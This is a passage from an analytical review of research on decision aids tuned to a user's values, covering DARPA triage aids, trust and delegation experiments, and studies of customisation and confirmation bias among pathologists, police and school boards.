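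This worked well with the model Llama 2 13B, whose combined accuracy score for high and low targets rose from 43.8 without tuning to 74.7 with the instruction and 84.3 with the voting added. With Falcon 7B, the score rose only from 41.3 to 42.4. The scenario writers themselves had decided which option counted as fair or unfair, and had tried to make this obvious to anyone who knew the definitions. The score of 84.3 therefore shows that the model can match its choices to a description of an attribute, but not that the aid would choose as any particular medic would.

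In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into software for comparing aids. A user picks a scenario, a language model, an attribute and a level, and sees the tuned and untuned recommendations side by side. In their example, a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. The untuned aid recommends treating the thief first. When set to a high level of moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well), the aid recommends treating the other person first and gives his greater "moral merit" as the reason.

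On the same triage dataset, instructions alone gave between 66 and 75 per cent accuracy, depending on the language model. Untuned models scored about 50 per cent, as one would expect, because the test targets both the high and the low version of each attribute, and a model that always gives the same answer will fit one of them. The best results in *ALIGN*, 81 and 83 per cent, came from Kaleido, a model that other researchers had built to judge how far an action supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido rates each option, and the software picks the one that best fits the target.

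### Scoring the options and picking the nearest

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed that idea into a method called few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute, the language model reads a definition and five similar cases that already have scores, which is the "few-shot" part. It then scores all the options in the new case together, from 0 to 1, and gives its reasons. Ordinary arithmetic does the rest. The software computes how far each option lies from the target and picks the nearest:

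distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are an option's scores on the attributes, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the person's targets.

Suppose a medic has targets of 0.8 for merit focus and 0.1 for affiliation focus, and she can treat either a soldier from her own unit who caused a crash or a stranger who got hurt pulling people out. The model scores treating the soldier at 0.2 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and treating the stranger at 0.9 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. The soldier's distance from her targets is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 and the stranger's is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, so the aid recommends the stranger. With the same scores, it would recommend the soldier to a colleague whose targets are 0.2 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation.

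The scores do not depend on the target, so the software can store them and use them for both medics without running the model again. Medics can also inspect the scores, so one who thinks the soldier deserves more than 0.2 for merit can at least see the number she disagrees with.

The method's accuracy was modest. With small language models, it chose the option nearest the target 55 to 56 per cent of the time, averaged over every possible target. Its best average was 68.4 per cent, with a much larger model and a sample of targets, on data where guessing would give 50 per cent. The data were moral questions from an internet forum and people's ratings of chatbot answers, not triage decisions. Kaleido did barely better than guessing on these data, despite its success in *ALIGN*, so a good result in one domain is a poor guide to results in another.

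A poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, applies the method to battlefield cases. In one, a medic has two patients: a soldier from her own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy fighter with a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement require her to treat American and other casualties neutrally. The untuned aid cites those rules and recommends the enemy fighter. The tuned aid has a target of 90 out of 100 for favouring one's own side. It scores treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, so it recommends the soldier, citing his "closer group affiliation".

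In the poster, this attribute is called ingroup bias, and McVay and colleagues define affiliation focus in nearly the same words. If a medic favours her own side, an aid that copies this attribute will advise her to keep doing so, even where the rules forbid it. A programme that tunes aids to real people has to decide which of their tendencies are values worth respecting, and it cannot decide this by measurement.

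The distance rule also affects the test of decision confirmation, because an aid that uses it can ignore facts the user has misjudged. In another of the poster's cases, patient A set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen. Patient B, one of the victims, has moderate bleeding from the arm. The untuned aid recommends A. When tuned to a high focus on moral judgement, it recommends B, because A meant to cause harm. The rule compares the options with the target only on moral responsibility. If A were bleeding faster, he would be no less responsible for the bomb, so the recommendation would presumably stay the same. A medic who had underestimated A's wound would therefore get no warning from this aid. Dr Anwar's aid did better, because it applied her weights to a probability calculated from the patient's data.

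Adding attributes that depend on medical facts would help, and the poster lists one based on how many patients are likely to survive. A target would still differ from Dr Sen's three-to-one ratio, though, because it sets how much of a tendency the chosen option should show but not how much better off a patient would have to be before the medic set the tendency aside. The distance formula also gives a gap of 0.3 the same weight on every attribute. Adams and colleagues name unequal weights as future work.

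Targets in the middle of the scale also cause trouble. If a medic's target is 0.5 and the options score 0 and 1, both are equally far from the target and the rule cannot choose. A real medic in the middle presumably decides on other grounds, such as who is bleeding more. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, found a related difficulty with instructions. They asked aids to choose insurance plans for three invented people with low, medium and high tolerance of risk. GPT-5, GPT-4 and an older technique that looks up similar past cases all chose correctly about 89 per cent of the time. The language models were nearly perfect for the people with low and high tolerance, and noticeably worse for the one in between. Moderate tolerance is hard to describe in words without borrowing from the extremes, whereas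 the older technique can take a target of 0.4 or 0.6 as a number.

### Scoring the match

An alignment score is a number for how closely an aid's decisions match a person's on the same kind of case. The poster uses a simple one. With all values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

alignment score = 1 − |average attribute value of the aid's choices − target|

If an aid's choices average 0.7 and the medic's target is 0.9, the aid scores 0.8. Tuning improved the score by an average of 31 per cent.

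An aid can match a person's average without matching her choices. Suppose a medic favours her own unit when wounds are grave and strangers when wounds are slight, so that her average is 0.5. An aid that did the reverse in every case would also average 0.5 and get a perfect score.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, ran into a different fault in single-number targets while measuring attributes for the programme. Their scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for aids that they had built to match perfectly. They switched to describing each person by a distribution, a smooth curve showing how often she makes choices at each level of an attribute. To compare a person's curve P with an aid's curve Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

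JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of the two curves, and KL(P ‖ M) is the average value of log(P/M) over choices drawn from P. The result is 0 if the curves coincide and grows as they overlap less. It reflects how much a person's choices vary as well as their average. The contrary aid would still score 0, a perfect match, because the curves show how often each kind of choice occurs but not in which cases.

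By the programme's own measure, tuning works. McVay and colleagues report that tuned aids matched their targets significantly better than untuned ones on all four attributes, and also when the target combined all four attributes of a real participant. (Better-matched aids also won more trust.)

### What the developers find difficult

According to Cohn and colleagues, the basic problem is that no established ground truth links attributes to decisions. For example, there is no reference answer for what a medic with a merit focus of 0.7 should do about the bomber. At first, experts assigned a fixed score to each possible choice, but such scores can carry the experts' own biases. Cohn and colleagues later gave a reference group both simple trade-off questions and realistic cases, and used the answers to estimate which choices people at each level of an attribute tend to make. They then placed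 each new person on the attribute's scale by comparing her choices with the group's. This removes some arbitrary judgement, but the measurement then depends on who was in the group.

There is also little time to question each person. Early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario. One study of 32 participants used about 12 per attribute, which proved too few for a detailed curve, and the next study asked only six per scenario. Smoothing the curves partly makes up for the missing data, but a smooth curve based on six answers can look more certain than it is.

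Participants in the 12-question study also often found the cases too unclear to apply their own priorities with confidence. In the next study, Cohn and colleagues added a standard estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were. If two medics see the same estimate and still choose differently, it is less likely that one of them misjudged the facts, as Dr Rao did.

It is still partly an open question whether such attributes are stable enough to copy. DARPA chose its research teams in June 2023, according to its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Two years later, DARPA's *SBIR*, a call for research proposals, still asked applicants to validate the hypothesis that attributes are measurable and that decisions can be linked to them. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025)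 states, "We need to understand what to align to." More encouragingly, McVay and colleagues found that the written assessment predicted what participants did in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is better support than another written test would be, although the slides do not give effect sizes.

The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a post by Kitware, the company that built several of the tuned aids. As of January 2026, the aids could also predict which attributes matter in a given case before weighing them, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). This partly fixes the problem of equal weights in the distance formula. But the second phase also aims to hand decisions over to software with no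 human in the loop. The software would then no longer be a decision aid, and nobody would be there to catch a mistake it had copied from its user.

### Milder tuning in ordinary products

Few clinicians will take a test of their merit focus. The products they use adapt to them less precisely, and most of the settings are not described in terms of values.

Even display preferences, which seem the most innocent, can include a threshold like Dr Sen's. A radiologist may want urgent cases at the top of the list, or may set a threshold by asking to see only findings above a certain confidence. The imaging tools that Kostick-Quenet lists go further and take that setting from a radiologist's past behaviour.

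An aid can also pick up values from the sources its user prefers. Professional bodies may read the same trials and recommend treatment at different levels of risk. If a doctor tells an aid to rely on the more cautious body's guidelines, she gets more cautious advice, with citations. The growth hormone case shows how much this could matter, since the boy's result counted as low in the United States but normal in many other countries.

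General chatbots such as ChatGPT add custom instructions, which the user writes once and which apply to every conversation, and memory, which carries details over from earlier conversations. A doctor could write in her instructions that she prefers conservative management. Basu's experiment gives some idea of how much this would affect a model's answers, although the stated values in it were the patient's. Basu added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to the two cases, and compared the models' aggressiveness ratings with and without them.

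The ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, depending on the model, or 13 to 27 per cent of the maximum. (Basu also gives the figure as 3 to 7 per cent, which does not fit the index reported in the same article.) When a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the expected direction every time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5 per cent of the time. Yet every answer from all four models acknowledged the patient's values, and nearly all stated that those values had influenced the recommendation.

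A custom instruction may therefore change how an answer sounds more than what it recommends. The doctor reads that the model has considered her conservative approach and feels that the advice suits her, even though the model might have recommended the same treatment to anyone. Basu tried several remedies on GPT-5.2. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced their effect. Making it score each treatment against those values increased their effect, much as scoring had helped with the triage aids, but the increase was not statistically significant with one case and thirteen conditions.

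A chatbot's memory is harder to check because the user does not have to write down any preferences. If Dr Rao asks a chatbot about her patients every day, it may retain that she tends to hold off on testing office workers. This tendency could shape the next answer she gets, even though she has never stated it as a value and would not defend it as one.

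## Trust and agreement when the aid matches its user

In the Moment tunes triage aids to individual medics in the hope that medics will trust such an aid and hand decisions over to it. Experiments show fairly consistently that people trust an aid more when it decides as they do, and that they follow its advice more when they have set it up themselves. There is much less evidence that they then make better decisions.

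### Medics trust an aid that decides as they do

McVay and colleagues tested the programme's idea on 64 military medical staff. The evaluators used each participant's answers to the attribute questions to pick the profiles closest to and furthest from the participant's own. Each participant saw decisions by an aid tuned to the close profile, an aid tuned to the distant one and an untuned baseline, and rated their trust in each.

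Participants trusted an aid more when its decisions were closer to their own answers. The correlation was 0.22 for profiles with one attribute and 0.23 for profiles that combined several. These correlations are modest. At 0.22, the match accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the matched aid or the baseline, they chose the matched aid 85 per cent of the time. The slides attribute this figure to "delegators", so it may exclude anyone unwilling to delegate at all. The two results are compatible because a forced choice does not measure the strength of a preference. A medic who would rate their trust in one aid at 3.6 out of 5 and in the other at 3.4 could choose the first every time.

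The baseline was an untuned language model, so the 85 per cent does not show how a matched aid would compare with an experienced colleague. Preferring a matched aid may not always be wise, either. A medic who favours her own side would presumably have more trust in the tuned aid that chose the wounded soldier over the enemy fighter, even though the rules of engagement required neutral treatment.

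*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on triage and similar decisions, states the same finding in its title. Britain has also run trials of the approach. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, participants did not learn that they were dealing with AI until after the exercise, and the analysis is still under way. Not knowing this makes participants more likely to judge the decisions on their merits, but it also means the trials will show less about how medics treat advice they know comes from software.

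Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot for the programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Each participant decided four written triage cases and saw what a simulated decision-maker had done in four similar ones. For example, if the participant could choose to treat a child who would have a better quality of life afterwards, so could the simulated decision-maker, but the injury and the child's sex were different. The simulated decision-maker made either the same kind of choice as the participant or the opposite one.

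A match between participant and decision-maker multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If half the participants would give a mismatched decision-maker a good rating, about 65 per cent would give a matched one a good rating. Part of the effect may come from the questionnaire, which asked not only about trustworthiness but also whether the decision-maker's approach was like the participant's own. Answers to that second question should rise with a match even if trust does not.

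The pilot also varied whether the decision-maker's choice came with an explanation. Some participants saw one automatically, some had to press a button to see it, and some got none. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the most effect when the participant and the decision-maker already agreed. If so, explanations would mainly reinforce what people already thought. But their regression suggests a slightly larger effect when the two disagreed. Having no explanation, rather than one behind a button, multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when they disagreed and by about 0.90 when they agreed. This difference was not statistically significant, so the pilot does not establish when explanations help.

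These studies measured trust and willingness to delegate, but not whether the decisions were good. The programme deliberately uses cases with no single right answer, which makes sense for comparing values. Treating real casualties also involves questions that have right answers, such as how fast someone is losing blood. A medic who likes an aid's choice between the thief and the bystander may start to trust its assessment of wounds as well, but the studies did not test whether this happens.

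Trusting a decision aid only because it shares the user's values would be a mistake. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate has to weigh how well an agent shares her values against how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do. The medics in the evaluation saw a good deal of evidence about the aid's values but very little about its accuracy.

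### More trust without clearly better results

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) measured results as well as trust in a computer game where players search a town for gunmen. At each of 40 buildings, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside. An aid then recommends either going straight in or sending for an armoured robot first. The robot takes about 15 seconds to arrive, and a player who meets a gunman without it loses health. The best choice therefore depends on how much the player cares about health relative to time.

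Students at the University of Michigan played three missions, each with a different version of the aid. The fixed aid assumed the player shared its weights. The observing aid estimated the player's weights from her choices but kept optimising for its own. The matching aid estimated her weights and adopted them.

Both learning versions used Bayes' rule. They began with a range of possible weights, and after each choice they assigned more probability to the weights that made that choice likely. If a player kept going straight into dangerous buildings, the estimate shifted towards a greater weight on saving time. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the aids began with an estimate based on earlier players of the game. In the second, with 24 students, they began with every possible weight equally likely.

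Bhat and colleagues scored each mission as

team performance = weight on health × percentage of health left + weight on time × percentage of time left

using the weights that the player had stated before the mission. The averages were as follows.

| Starting estimate | Aid | Trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on earlier players | Fixed | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
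| Based on earlier players | Observing | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Based on earlier players | Matching | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| All weights equally likely | Fixed | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| All weights equally likely | Observing | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| All weights equally likely | Matching | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

When the starting estimate was good, matching the aid to its user brought no benefit. Players were less willing to rely on the matching aid in future than on the fixed one, at 3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Bhat and colleagues suggest this is because an aid that adjusts itself is harder to predict. They say matching brought no benefit because the earlier players came from the same population and mostly cared more about health, so their average already suited the new players. A hospital with a well-chosen default might also find that personal tuning adds nothing. To learn whether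 tuning is worth the trouble, it should compare the tuned aid with the best default it can find.

In the second experiment, matching raised trust by about half, and players followed the advice at 89 per cent of the buildings instead of 70. They also felt that they had done better and were less frustrated. Team performance did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but with only 24 players and widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the performance measure used each player's own stated weights, which should have favoured the matching aid.

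The matching aid, though, learned from what players did, not from the weights they stated. It could have learned the wrong weights from a player who misjudged the danger, as happened with Dr Rao's records.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a simulation of the same task to ask when a mismatch costs trust. In their model, the probability that a player follows a recommendation is

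t + (1 − t) × q

where t is her trust and q is the probability that she would choose the same action by her own judgement. If her trust is 0.6 and she is otherwise undecided between the two actions, she follows the advice with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. After each building she looks back. If the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative, by her own weights, her trust tends to rise. Otherwise it tends to fall.

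Cautious players with daring aids, and daring players with cautious ones, could end the mission with very little trust in their aids, mainly when threats were common. The simulation's penalties for injury and delay may explain this. If a building turned out to be empty, going straight in was the better choice however a player weighed the two, because it saved time and nobody got hurt. The weighting mattered only if there was a gunman inside, when the player had to compare an injury with a delay. When threats are rare, players with opposite values will therefore agree in hindsight about most of the buildings.

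This also explains why trust was generally very low when an extremely cautious player had an equally cautious aid. The aid sensibly recommended the robot because of the risk, but at low threat levels most buildings were empty, and the player judged the advice by what she found. A doctor could lose trust in a well-matched aid in the same way. Suppose Dr Sen follows her weights and treats a hundred patients who each have a 35 per cent probability of tuberculosis. About 65 of them will turn out not to have had it. If she judges each recommendation by its outcome, her aid will seem to be wrong about two times in three. The simulation assumes that people judge advice this way, so it cannot show how many really do.

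### Setting up the aid oneself

In the studies so far, the researchers or the software matched the aid to the user. Dr Sen typed in her own ratio, and doing so might affect how she treats the advice, whatever ratio she chose. Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, calls this effect customisation bias: people agree more with an aid's advice, good or bad, because they set it up themselves.

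Solomon tested for it with a baseball prediction game. The final sample was 168 people recruited online who had passed a quiz on the sport. They predicted the scores of 12 past games from statistics about the teams, whose names were hidden. A perfect prediction earned 20 points. Players lost 10 points for picking the wrong winner and one point for every run they were off on each team's score.

For each game, an aid recommended a score that it had supposedly calculated from the statistics, but Solomon had fixed all 12 recommendations in advance. Eight gave the exact score. The other four named the wrong winner and would have earned only five points each. Players knew that the recommendations earned 15 points on average and varied a lot in quality, but not which ones were poor.

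Before each recommendation, 49 players chose one to five of 27 statistics, such as home runs or winning percentage, for the aid to emphasise. They thought this changed the recommendations, but the choices had no effect. The other 119 players saw the same screen with the statistics already selected and locked.

People may distrust settings that they would not have chosen, which could have biased a simple comparison of these groups. So Solomon first asked everyone how informative each statistic was, then gave each player in the locked group the settings of the customiser whose answers were most like theirs. The matching worked well, with the two groups' ratings of their settings differing by only 0.17 on a five-point scale. The assignment was not strictly random, because Solomon had to run the customisers first to get their settings, but he found no meaningful differences between the groups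 in background or in general trust in decision aids.

The customisers picked the aid's winner about 7 percentage points more often than the other group (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1 to 13). Before seeing each recommendation, the two groups gave similar ratings of how well they expected the aid to do. Afterwards, customisers did not rate the aid as more accurate, but they felt more in control of it and said it had been more important to their decisions.

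In general, expectations did affect how much people followed the aid. In a second experiment with 62 people, Solomon told one group that the aid averaged 18 points and had error-free data, and told the other that it averaged 12 and had faulty data. He also gave the first group settings that looked more sensible. The first group expected more of the aid and followed it more, although both groups received recommendations of the same quality. Customisation bias must have some other cause, since the customisers in the first experiment expected no more of the aid than the other participants did.

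The customisers' total scores were no higher or lower than the locked group's. The customisers followed poor advice slightly more often, while the locked group rejected good advice slightly more often. Extra agreement did not help even though two thirds of the advice was perfect, but players were already following most of the good advice. Suppose a player follows seven of the eight good recommendations and two of the four poor ones. She rejects one good recommendation and two poor ones. If having set up the aid herself makes her accept one of those three at random, it is twice as likely to be a poor one.

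Similarly, how much a doctor gains from agreeing with an aid more often depends on how good its advice is in the cases where she would otherwise have rejected it. An aid can be right most of the time and still be wrong in most of those cases.

### Does confirmation bias explain it?

Solomon considered a plausible way that customising an aid could lead it to confirm its user's views. A player looks over the statistics and decides that the away team will win because it has the better pitcher. She tells the aid to emphasise pitching. The aid recommends the away team, and she takes this as support for her original view.

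The settings in the experiment did not affect the recommendations, but by chance the recommended winner was sometimes the team that was stronger in the emphasised statistics. When this happened, players agreed more with the recommendations. If confirmation bias were the cause, the effect should have been larger among customisers, because only they could choose settings to suit their opinions. Solomon found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that confirmation bias was not responsible. He suggests instead that people see advice that fits the settings, infer that the aid is working as intended, and mistake this for a sign that the advice is good.

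This is reasonable evidence that people were not choosing settings to get the answer they wanted, but weaker evidence against confirmation bias in general. Players in the locked group had also seen the statistics and could have formed an opinion before the recommendation appeared. Their settings emphasised statistics they found informative, so a recommendation that fitted the settings would often have fitted their opinion too. Confirmation bias could have been equally strong in both groups, which would have produced the same result.

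The comparison was also imprecise. Judging by the standard error Solomon gives, the effect of fit among customisers could have been anywhere from a small fraction of the effect in the locked group to nearly one and a half times as large. In a better test, players would make a prediction before seeing the recommendation, and the researchers would then check whether customisers gave more weight to advice that agreed with their prediction.

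The result also doesn't explain the 7 points. Solomon mentions effort as a possible cause, because people value things more when they have helped make them, and may be too tired after adjusting the settings to examine the advice closely. Another possibility is an illusion of control, as in a card game where people bet more on a card they had picked blindly than on one dealt to them. If that illusion were the whole explanation, the bias might disappear when the settings really worked, because later research found that people with a lot of control tend to underestimate it.

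### When the settings work

Solomon's third experiment used an aid with working settings. Participants chose from a list of exercises to suit preferences that Solomon assigned them. For example, they might earn 30 points if the exercise was fun and 20 if it was not strenuous, up to a maximum of 80. One group had no aid. A second group got lists from an aid and could set how hard and how sociable the workout should be and which muscles it should use, and could rank these by importance. A third group received lists that pilot users had generated for the same preferences, and a fourth saw both kinds of list. The two kinds were about equally good on average.

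Customisation bias appeared again. After adjusting for list quality, people who saw only a list based on their own settings had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing something from it, compared with people who saw only a list based on someone else's. People who saw both lists chose an exercise on their own list in 67 per cent of rounds and one on the other list in 37 per cent. Both figures include the 27 per cent of rounds in which the exercise was on both lists. Adding the second list did not significantly reduce agreement with the customised one, although Solomon had hoped it would act as a second opinion.

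On average, no group made better decisions than any other, including the group without an aid. But people who got better lists of recommendations scored higher.

A value-matched aid is more like the exercise aid than the baseball aid. In the baseball game, players' settings could not affect the advice, so the extra agreement must have come from setting the aid up or from something that went with it. In the exercise task, the participant had another reason to agree, because the list was calculated from settings that expressed her own reading of the preferences. If she had misread what the preferences called for, the list would tend to contain the same mistake, and she would find it convincing for the same reason she had made the mistake.

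Solomon reports a similar result from an earlier study of a clinical aid whose users wrote their own queries. Users with enough expertise to write good queries generally knew the right decision already and just confirmed it. Users without that expertise also tended to confirm their first idea, which was often wrong.

There is still a good case for letting people adjust an aid. Many people are reluctant to follow an algorithm even when it outperforms human judgement, and adjusting a few settings might make Dr Anwar willing to keep consulting her aid. Solomon thinks customisation probably helps when the advice is highly reliable, but is a problem when users need to sort good advice from bad.

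His baseball experiment also suggests a compromise. Players with locked settings had as much confidence in the aid as those who customised it, but followed it less automatically. A hospital could give a new doctor the settings of colleagues who answer questions about values as she does, so that the aid roughly fits her without her having built it. She might use it less than one she had customised, but the experiment could not test this because every player had to look at the recommendation.

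### Choosing whom to ask

Someone who can choose between several aids might pick the one that agrees with her. Psychologists use the term "selective exposure" for the tendency to choose information that fits one's existing views. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that seems to contradict this tendency.

Researchers first measured the values of 121 people with a standard questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a person must choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who ranked kindness above achievement, the fully matched adviser recommended the party because attending shows care. Another adviser also recommended the party, but because it would be good for the participant's reputation. The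 third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of cases, they chose the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31 per cent of cases, and the one that shared only their decision in 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it is based on something they care about.

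That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. The researchers inferred each participant's "own" decision from the questionnaire, and someone who values kindness above achievement may still want to stay at home and prepare. Suppose that participants chose an adviser that recommended what they would do, and that the questionnaire predicted this correctly 60 per cent of the time. Two advisers recommended the predicted decision, so they would share those choices and get about 30 per cent each. The only adviser that recommended the alternative would get the remaining 40 per cent. The study found almost exactly these figures. Its result is therefore compatible with people wanting to hear their own view, and a clear test would have to ask participants for that view before they chose an adviser.

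Preferences shifted when participants imagined giving the same advisers new tasks, such as drafting a message or screening job candidates. The fully matched adviser gained 13 percentage points relative to the one that recommended the opposite, though no adviser had a clear lead. Greater autonomy may not explain the shift, because the tasks differed from the dilemmas in several ways and participants could no longer see what each adviser would recommend.

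One of the three advisers was built to share both the participant's values and the decision those values favoured. Participants still refused all three in 12 per cent of choices about consulting an adviser, 27 per cent of choices about letting one draft a message and 38 per cent of choices about letting one act for them. Participants who more strongly preferred one of the competing values over the other were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or accept a draft. The third with the strongest preferences turned down a draft 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest.

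## How clinicians and officials treat advice that confirms or contradicts them

A value-matched aid agrees with its user more often than an ordinary aid would, so its effect depends partly on what people do with agreement. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary aids. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on how clinicians use AI, distinguishes three errors that a doctor and an aid can make together:

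- In a true conflict error, the doctor is wrong and the aid is right, but she keeps her own view.
- In a false conflict error, the doctor is right and the aid is wrong, but she gives way.
- In a false confirmation error, both are wrong in the same way, and the aid's agreement reassures her.

Confirmation bias leads to true conflict errors, and automation bias leads to false conflict errors. Either can lead to false confirmation, in which the AI confirms a user's wrong judgment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. False confirmation accounted for two thirds of all the errors. Almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, understandably, since the AI had given them no reason to. The share of errors due to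 false confirmation also depends on how often the AI made the same mistakes as the physicians, and fitting an aid to its user can change how often that happens.

### Pathologists who get a second opinion

Rosbach and colleagues ran their own experiment on a routine task in pathology, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum share of tumour DNA, so if a pathologist wrongly judges that a sample meets the minimum, the test may miss a mutation. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree.

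Nearly all of the 28 participants were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again, this time with a real AI model's estimates. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second timer.

To study false confirmation, Rosbach and colleagues kept only the cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. They then compared how far the AI's estimate was from the expert's first estimate and from the final one. The coefficient relating the second distance to the first was 0.61. When the AI's estimate was 10 points from the expert's first estimate, the final estimate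 tended to be about 6 points from the AI's, and when it was 30 points away, about 18.

This result alone does not show confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39 per cent of the way towards the AI, whatever it recommended, would produce the same coefficient. Rosbach and colleagues recognise the problem, so they also estimated how much weight the experts gave to each figure:

final estimate = a × own first estimate + b × AI's estimate + a constant

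When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's and wrong in the same direction, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.25 and the AI's had 0.60. When the AI's estimate was further away, the weights were 0.47 for the expert's and 0.43 for the AI's. The experts seem to have relied more on the AI when it roughly repeated their own mistake.

The contrast is probably less sharp than these weights suggest. Two figures that are never more than 15 points apart rise and fall together from image to image, and a regression then has trouble telling their weights apart. Rosbach and colleagues also report a simpler measure, the share of the distance to the AI's figure that an expert moved:

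reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

An expert who starts at 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance, which gives a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance was slightly higher when the AI's estimate was close to the expert's (0.55) than when it was far away (0.49). Giving less weight to a distant estimate can also be sensible, because an AI that reports 80 per cent where an experienced pathologist sees 30 may well have misread the image.

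Confidence differed more. On a five-point scale, the experts' average confidence in their wrong estimates was 3.87 when the AI's estimate was close to their first one and 3.24 when it was far from it. Some of that gap may come from the images, if the experts and the AI tended to come close on the ones that looked clearer.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found a similar preference in mental health. Professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw a mock AI triage recommendation. According to *What's the Difference?*, they trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues add that psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion. The study measured acceptance as an intention, by how likely participants thought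 they were to accept the advice.

### Police officers and school boards

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested the same idea on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to intercept the suspects in each. A mock AI recommended either the place that police experience would favour or the other one, with or without a short explanation. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place experience would favour. For example, officers expect suspects to flee by motorway after a cash-machine robbery.

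Across 294 responses, officers' trust in advice that fitted police experience averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale. For advice that went against it, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Fitting police experience raised trust by an estimated 0.38 points, and each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.3. Even advice that went against experience scored above the midpoint of 4, so the effect is weaker than Selten and colleagues suggest when they conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought.

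Explanations had no statistically significant effect. The best estimate was a gain of 0.13 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.40, about as large as the effect of fit. A larger experiment might find that explanations help, but clinical evidence gives little reason to expect it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of trials of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

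The police experiment cannot separate bias from expertise. If robbers usually take the motorway, an officer who puts more trust in advice to watch the motorway is using what she knows. Testing a stereotype separates the two better, because a teacher's surname is no evidence of how well she teaches.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to act as the board of a Dutch school and decide which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, participants saw a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. Half read that the score came from an algorithm and half that it came from consultants. Both groups read that it was 95 per cent accurate.

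In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most participants followed the written assessment. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to consultants, but the comparison could not detect people who deferred too much to both.

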